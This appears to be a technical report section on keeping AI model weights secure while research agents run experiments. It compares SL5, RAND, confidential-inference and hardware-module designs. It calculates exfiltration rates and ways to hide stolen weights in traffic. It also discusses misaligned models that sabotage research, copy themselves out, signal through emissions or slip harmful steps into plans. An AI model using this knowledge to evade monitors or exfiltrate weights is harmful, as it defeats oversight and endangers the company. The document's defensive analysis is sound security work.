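The easiest step is to give the small experiments their own GPUs, on machines that have never held protected weights and have no route to those that do. This removes a large amount of unreviewed code from the weight hosts, and researchers don't have to change how they work.

The main drawback is idle hardware. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, four GPUs reserved for a reward model averaged only 7.4% utilization because work came in bursts. Moving reward work to a shared service raised utilization to 88%. A busy research group would use its reserved GPUs more evenly, but some machines in either the protected or the open group would still be idle while the other group had a queue. Before moving a machine from the protected group to the open one, the company should erase its disks and clear its GPU memory.

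An agent with separate GPUs and generous access to the gateway could also copy the model through distillation, without stealing its weights. The company should therefore limit and log research agents' requests as it would a customer's. The code and results of small experiments are valuable too, because they can help a competitor build a comparable model.

### Reviewed and signed jobs

Some experiments have to run beside the weights, and the company can require approval for each program that does. Thiergart and colleagues require protected machines to run only code that has been tested and signed. An agent could submit its program to be checked by reviewers and automatic tests. A build system would then package the program with everything it needs, compute a hash (a short number that changes if anybody alters the package), and sign the hash with a secret key. The weight host would refuse any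 package without a valid signature.

A signature proves that the program is the one the reviewers approved, but the reviewers may have missed something. It also proves very little if the program can load other code. If the package contains a Python interpreter that runs any script in a certain folder, an attacker can change a script without invalidating the signature. The signature must therefore cover the settings and all code, and the program should read its data in a format that cannot contain code.

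Programs that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. One might save part of the model to a temporary file for faster loading, and another might copy temporary files into a report. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips cannot prevent such combinations. Giving each job an empty disk and deleting everything but its approved output would prevent this particular leak.

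Review also takes time. If 1% of 30,000 agents need the weights and each submits one program a day, reviewing the 300 programs at half an hour each would take about 19 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. If each agent submitted one program an hour around the clock, the company would need 450 reviewers. Other models could do most of the checking, but they may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. OpenAI's review by several senior managers suits a few large training runs better than thousands of small experiments.

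### Services that run an approved experiment

If many agents need the same kinds of experiment, the company can review the programs once and offer them as a service. An agent would submit a dataset, choose an experiment from a list and receive the result. It would never send code to the weight host. Companies have long sold fine-tuning this way. The customer uploads examples and receives the name of a new model, which can be used only through the gateway.

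A research service could offer a few more operations, such as training a probe on a chosen layer or disabling one part of the model and reporting how the model's test score changes. There are few detailed public accounts of such services inside AI companies, so it is unclear how much research these services could support.

The service's safety depends largely on the size of its answers. A score rounded to three digits carries about 10 bits of information, so an attacker would need at least 800 billion such answers to copy a terabyte. Larger results, such as probes, need a limit that applies to all agents together. If 300 agents each took out a megabyte a day and pooled their results, they would need about nine years to copy a terabyte but only about four hours to copy a 52-megabyte adapter.

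Fine-tuning services need a further check because they produce new weights. An agent could submit examples that teach a model to hide certain behaviour, and that model might later help train or evaluate others. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking every later use of a misaligned model, including data generation and scoring. These records could also help the company find forgotten copies of the weights. A new model should also pass an independent evaluation before the company uses it in any of its own research.

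Exploratory research is the hardest to accommodate. An interpretability researcher may write ten versions of a program in a day, each prompted by something odd in the last result, so a fixed list of experiments cannot cover them. An agent can do much of this exploration with a public model on the separate GPUs, then submit the finished program for review and run it once on the protected model. This does not work when the behaviour appears only in the largest models. In those cases, a few researchers and agents will still need direct access to the weights, on machines that return very little data and have no internet connection.

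## High-security designs built around isolated weights

The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as version 0.1 in March 2026, has the most detailed existing rules for keeping agents and their tools away from model weights. It is meant for companies that expect a leading state to try to steal their models with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for one operation.

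The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and adds it to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST (2026) put a talk about the draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security, but has not adopted the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at AI companies fall short of SL5. On the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

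### Two protected areas, one inside the other

Thiergart and colleagues divide a company's protected systems into two areas. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It can cover several buildings, as long as the links between them pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for the protected models and the programs that work directly on their weights.

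The draft requires signed software in the enclaves that hold the weights and bans interactive coding environments, such as notebooks, there. Code that has not been through full human review may run in the outer network, but only in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This is allowed mainly so that protected models can write and run their own research experiments.

The draft doesn't name harnesses or retrieval services, but most parts of an agent are easy to place in its design. In the example of the programmer with the failing tests, the weight host would be in an enclave, with the gateway at its edge. The harness, session log and retrieval service don't need the weights, so they would be in the outer network. The tests would run in one of the confined machines.

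The forum page about the error message is harder to provide. All data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where automatic detectors check it for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) and similar attacks. People then review all or a sample of what the detectors quarantine. The agent could read the page only if someone had already copied it in and it had passed these checks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. If a malicious page got through and hijacked the agent, though, the agent would have no internet connection for sending data out.

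### The limit on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to hold even if an attacker controls software inside the enclave and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate. Each company has to choose one that makes copying its model take too long to be worthwhile.

Suppose a company wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year. The limit is then

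10¹² bytes / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes per second,

or about 8,000 tokens per second at four bytes each. That is enough for 400 agents that each write 20 tokens a second, but far too little for the 30,000 that Anthropic reported running at once. At the same speed, those agents would need 2.4 megabytes per second. An attacker who could use all of that capacity would have the model in under five days.

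Staff would notice such a theft, because the agents would stop receiving answers. An attacker who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need about 16 months to copy them. The draft also requires monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden data, which could catch a slow theft. But the company would then rely partly on detection, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where it isn't. A model that generates video could break this assumption, as could a small add-on to a model. At 32 kilobytes per second, an attacker could copy out the law firm's 52-megabyte adapter in 27 minutes. A company with several enclaves also has to divide the limit among them, since an attacker could take a different part of the model from each.

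Data going into the enclave has no such limit, which suits agents well, since they send the model far more than it returns.

### Moving software inside to save bandwidth

Thiergart and colleagues let companies place data-intensive systems inside the enclave so that the data never has to cross the boundary. This exception conflicts with two of their other rules, which limit enclaves to the minimum necessary software and exclude systems that don't need the weights.

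The exception makes sense for a program that analyzes hidden states, such as one that trains a probe. It also makes sense for a store of KV caches, because sending out the cache for one long conversation with Llama 3.3 70B would take 12 days at 32 kilobytes per second.

Agent tools have a much weaker case for the exception, because web pages, screenshots, search results and test logs all travel toward the model, and the limit doesn't apply in that direction. The signing rule also excludes sandboxes, because they run code that a model has just written and nobody has reviewed. A harness or a search index could be signed, though, and a company that wanted faster agents might be tempted to use the exception for them.

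Every program added to the enclave gives an attacker another way in. An intruder who exploited a flaw in a cache server might be able to alter the weights or stop the service, but could not send the weights out any faster, because the limit on outgoing data covers the whole enclave. A company could reduce this risk by putting such systems in their own section of the enclave, with a connection to the weight hosts that carries only the data they need.

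The limit also doesn't cover physical drives. Transfers too large for the network must go by encrypted physical media, and one drive can hold an entire model. Operations on the weights therefore need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

Drives are also the only practical way to move a large model between enclaves. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. These restrictions could rule out training one model at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might work if the sites exchanged updates by drive once a day. That would be a large change from current practice, since Alibaba's system sent out new weights about every six minutes in one test.

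### Sending less out

A company can also keep systems outside and reduce what the model sends them. The draft suggests stripping the reasoning tokens from each answer before it leaves. If nine-tenths of what the 30,000 agents write is reasoning, this cuts their traffic to 240 kilobytes per second, and copying the model would take 48 days instead of five. Packing each token number into 17 bits, which is enough for a vocabulary of 128,000, would extend the copying time to about three months.

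Removing the reasoning makes the agents harder to supervise. OpenAI's monitors read its models' written reasoning, and a monitor in the outer network could no longer do so. The company would have to run the monitor in the enclave and send out only its alerts. The harness also couldn't include earlier reasoning when it resends the history. The model would have to work without that reasoning, or the enclave would have to store it for each session, which would put some session data back on the weight hosts' side.

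Another suggestion is to let the protected model plan an experiment and have less capable models in the outer network carry it out. A plan of 1,500 tokens takes up 6 kilobytes. A less capable model might then write 200,000 tokens of code and commands, none of which would count against the enclave's limit on outgoing data. If the experiment failed, that model could send the full error log back for advice, since incoming data is unlimited.

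This works only if the smaller model is good enough to follow the plan and the company can tolerate a higher risk of losing it. Thiergart and colleagues allow lower-risk models to run outside the enclaves, but still without internet access. The plans could become the weak point, because a capable model acting to mislead its overseers could include a harmful step that the smaller model might not recognize.

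For experiments that produce large amounts of data, the draft recommends combining the results inside the enclave or extracting only the necessary part, such as a finished probe.

### Why a web-browsing product doesn't fit

The SL5 Network has no external connections and no components that the public can reach, so an agent that browses the live web cannot run in it. Even a plain chatbot would violate these restrictions, because its customers connect over the internet.

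A company that sells access to a model has to keep a copy outside the SL5 Network, where it is less protected and a thief could steal it instead. The draft is therefore useful mainly for models that a company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues' primary use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research, at which point they expect a model to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

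Working in such a network would also be difficult for employees. All of its equipment, including the computers people use to reach it, must be in "Red Zones", secure rooms modeled on those where US agencies handle classified intelligence. These rooms have no wireless devices or video calls. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The clearance rule covers the outer network as well as the enclaves, so a researcher who never works with the weights would still need the top clearance or a constant escort. A company with thousands of researchers would probably give this access to only some of them.

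A public service could adopt the enclave rules without cutting itself off from the internet. It would keep signed software, a narrow gateway and a limit on outgoing data, and run all tools outside the enclave. But the limit protects a busy service poorly. If customers receive 10 million tokens a second, the limit must allow 40 megabytes a second, enough to carry out a terabyte in seven hours.

Setting a separate limit for each copy of the model would help. If 1,000 copies share the work, each needs only 40 kilobytes per second, so an attacker who controls one copy would need more than nine months to steal the weights. Controlling all 1,000 would bring that back down to seven hours.

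### Models that work against the company

Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside machines, which they treat as a kind of insider. They include no measures specific to such misaligned models in version 0.1. They argue that defenses against state attackers largely protect against such models too, and say that later versions will probably address the problem more directly.

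The argument holds best for theft, because the limit on outgoing data works the same whether a spy or the model itself is trying to get the weights out. The draft also requires shielded racks for machines that process protected models, to stop attackers from picking up the machines' electromagnetic emissions. One stated reason is that an advanced model might deliberately vary those emissions to send messages.

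Sabotage is different because the model may not need to break any rule. If an agent hides a flaw well enough in code meant for an enclave, the company will sign it. The draft says the confined machines should have limited privileges, but OpenAI's July incident showed that agents on separate machines can cooperate through a shared package server. A company that follows the draft would therefore have to write its own rules for services that several sandboxes share.

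### Four other designs

Other organizations have drawn the boundary around the weights in different places. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running finished models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the boundary around protected memory inside a server. NVIDIA uses the same technology to let customers run proprietary models in their own data centers without being able to read the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights.

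| Design | Inside the boundary | Where an agent's tools would run | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | Weights and the signed programs that use them | Confined machines in the outer network | A partial draft |
| RAND's data centers | Trained models and fixed software | Outside the facility | An architecture that still needs detailed design |
| Confidential inference | A small program, the weights and users' data | Outside the protected memory | Design principles, commercial hardware and sample projects |
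| NVIDIA's reference design | The inference program and the weights | The customer's other machines | A reference implementation |
| Secure weight module | The weights, and probably the chips that use them | Outside the module | A proposal |

The column on tools is partly inference, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention retrieval and MCP only as sources of input, and neither RAND's summary of its design nor NVIDIA's introduction discusses tools.

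### RAND's data centers with one-way links

RAND's facilities would only run trained models, on hardware and software built for that purpose. Each facility would have strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so data can't travel back.

A service that answers questions needs at least two one-way links, one for requests and one for answers. An attacker who gets a malicious request into the facility can't take data out over the same link. The data would have to leave over the answer link, where a small program could check every message. One drawback is that ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm each delivery, which a one-way link makes impossible. The sender therefore has to transmit extra data that the receiver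 can use to repair errors.

RAND wants designers to formally verify the rules for exchanging data between the parts, which means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification. The proof for a program that checks answers might show that, for every possible input, the program forwards either nothing or a list of at most *n* whole numbers, each from 0 to *V* − 1, where *V* is the vocabulary size. That is feasible for a short program but would be extremely hard for an inference engine like vLLM. Even with this proof, an attacker inside could encode the weights as valid token numbers, so the facility would still need to restrict how much data leaves.

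The design appears to have grown out of *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, which Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, presented in March 2026. They started from the steps that a data center must perform and removed every feature it could do without, which left fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that may be slow or intermittent. They also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefits. vLLM's record supports this conclusion, since many of its serious flaws were in features that a machine built only to turn tokens into tokens would not have.

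Slow answers would be a serious problem for agents. If each exchange with the model took ten minutes longer, the 41-call task would take almost seven extra hours. If answers left the building once a day, the task would take about six weeks. Such a facility is better suited to single questions, or to a model that writes a complete script for other machines to run. Fixed software also makes it harder to adopt new models, which often need changes to the engine.

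RAND accepts that these constraints limit general use and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It claims that organizations can build them now with proven technology. In its 2024 study, RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5, though the new claim covers only a narrow use. RAND's next recommended steps are detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet tested the claim on a working facility.

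### Protected memory inside a server

Confidential inference addresses a different problem, how to run a model on a machine whose operator should not be able to read it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware keeps inaccessible even to the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the protected program an enclave, but it may be only one program on a server, while a Weight Enclave is a whole network of machines.

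In their design, the weights are stored in encrypted form, and the program gets the key in four steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software in it.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash and the public key.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
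4. The enclave recovers the key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to the rest of its host. Programs outside the enclave fetch the encrypted weights, contact the key service and pass on users' requests. A web page or document would enter through the same tunnel as part of the model's input, so the tools that fetch it can stay outside.

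Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything on the host except the enclave. Running an agent's sandbox on the same machine as the weights would still be unwise, because the enclave's protection may not be perfect. They warn that flaws in processors and GPUs could reveal protected memory, and an attacker in a sandbox on the same machine would be well placed to exploit them. Using separate machines as well as protected memory is safer, because an attacker then has to defeat both.

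Protected memory also doesn't protect against flaws in the program inside it. If an operator put all of vLLM in an enclave, an attacker who exploited its JPEG 2000 bug would be running code where the weights are decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the enclave program to do only what inference requires and to include as little outside software as possible. They also mention protecting a whole virtual machine, which is simpler but brings the operating system and its services inside the boundary. A buyer should ask what else runs in that virtual machine, because an agent's tools could be there too.

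The key service is another target. If it belongs to a cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could change one rule and decrypt the weights without compromising the enclave. If the key service still accepts an outdated enclave program with a known flaw, an attacker can also start that version, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. An operator who fixes a bug in the engine should withdraw the old version's access to the key at the same time.

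Thiergart and colleagues want to move the boundary into the AI chip, so that the weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip and are never exposed to the server's main processor. Current products don't go that far. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected environment on the main processor. In their draft, they also suggest two ways to stop an attacker from combining harmless operations into a leak. The chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, or developers could merge many operations into one program that reviewers can check as a whole.

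Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) says the confidential inference paper expands on RAND's brief advice on the subject for SL4 and SL5. The paper sets out principles rather than describing a finished system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell much of the underlying technology, and the sample projects the paper cites mainly aim to protect users' data, not weights.

### Proprietary models in the customer's data center

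NVIDIA's reference design would give the law firm an alternative to running an open-weight model. The provider delivers an encrypted model to the firm's own machines, and a service releases the key only after checking the hardware and software there. The firm decides what to send the model, where the answers go and what the system may log. The provider keeps control of the weights but doesn't see the questions or answers.

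The firm could run its harness, sandboxes and document search on other machines, as it would with an open model. This suits agents that work with confidential files, because documents and tool results stay in the building. NVIDIA describes a reference implementation that uses components from Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, and from the security company Fortanix. This puts the design closer to practical use than the others, though a reference implementation shows how the parts fit together without showing how well they withstand a determined attack.

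The main weakness is that the hardware sits in the building of the party that should not be able to read the weights. That party can open the machine, attach probes or keep it for months. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the security guarantees for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. A law firm is unlikely to try such an attack, but a state that obtained the same machine through a front company might.

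The provider also loses its usual defenses against misuse. It can't see the traffic, so it can't check the logs for signs of distillation. It could build a request limit into the approved program, which the customer can't change without losing the key. It could also add automatic checks there, but each one would put more software beside the weights.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. A tamper-proof module for weights came eighth in importance, and confidential computing came fourth. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies. The paper discloses this and lists the recommendations that match Irregular's services, and the module is not among them.

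The closest existing product is the hardware security module, which banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. It signs or decrypts data on request, has no command for revealing a protected key, and may erase its contents if someone opens it. A weight module would protect a model's weights in the same way, accepting tokens and returning tokens. RAND's 2024 study described something similar as one option for SL5. Tools, retrieval and user sessions would have to run outside the module, because a device with such a narrow purpose could not run them.

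Weights are much harder to protect this way than keys because they are so much larger. A key is usually a few hundred bytes at most, and a small chip can do all the computation that uses it. A large model may take up a terabyte and need many GPUs. Those GPUs would have to be inside the module too, because an attacker could copy the weights from ordinary GPUs outside it. The module might then be as large as a server rack, with power and cooling passing through its tamper-resistant shell. When a GPU failed, a technician would have to open the module, which would erase the weights, and the company would need a secure way to reload them.
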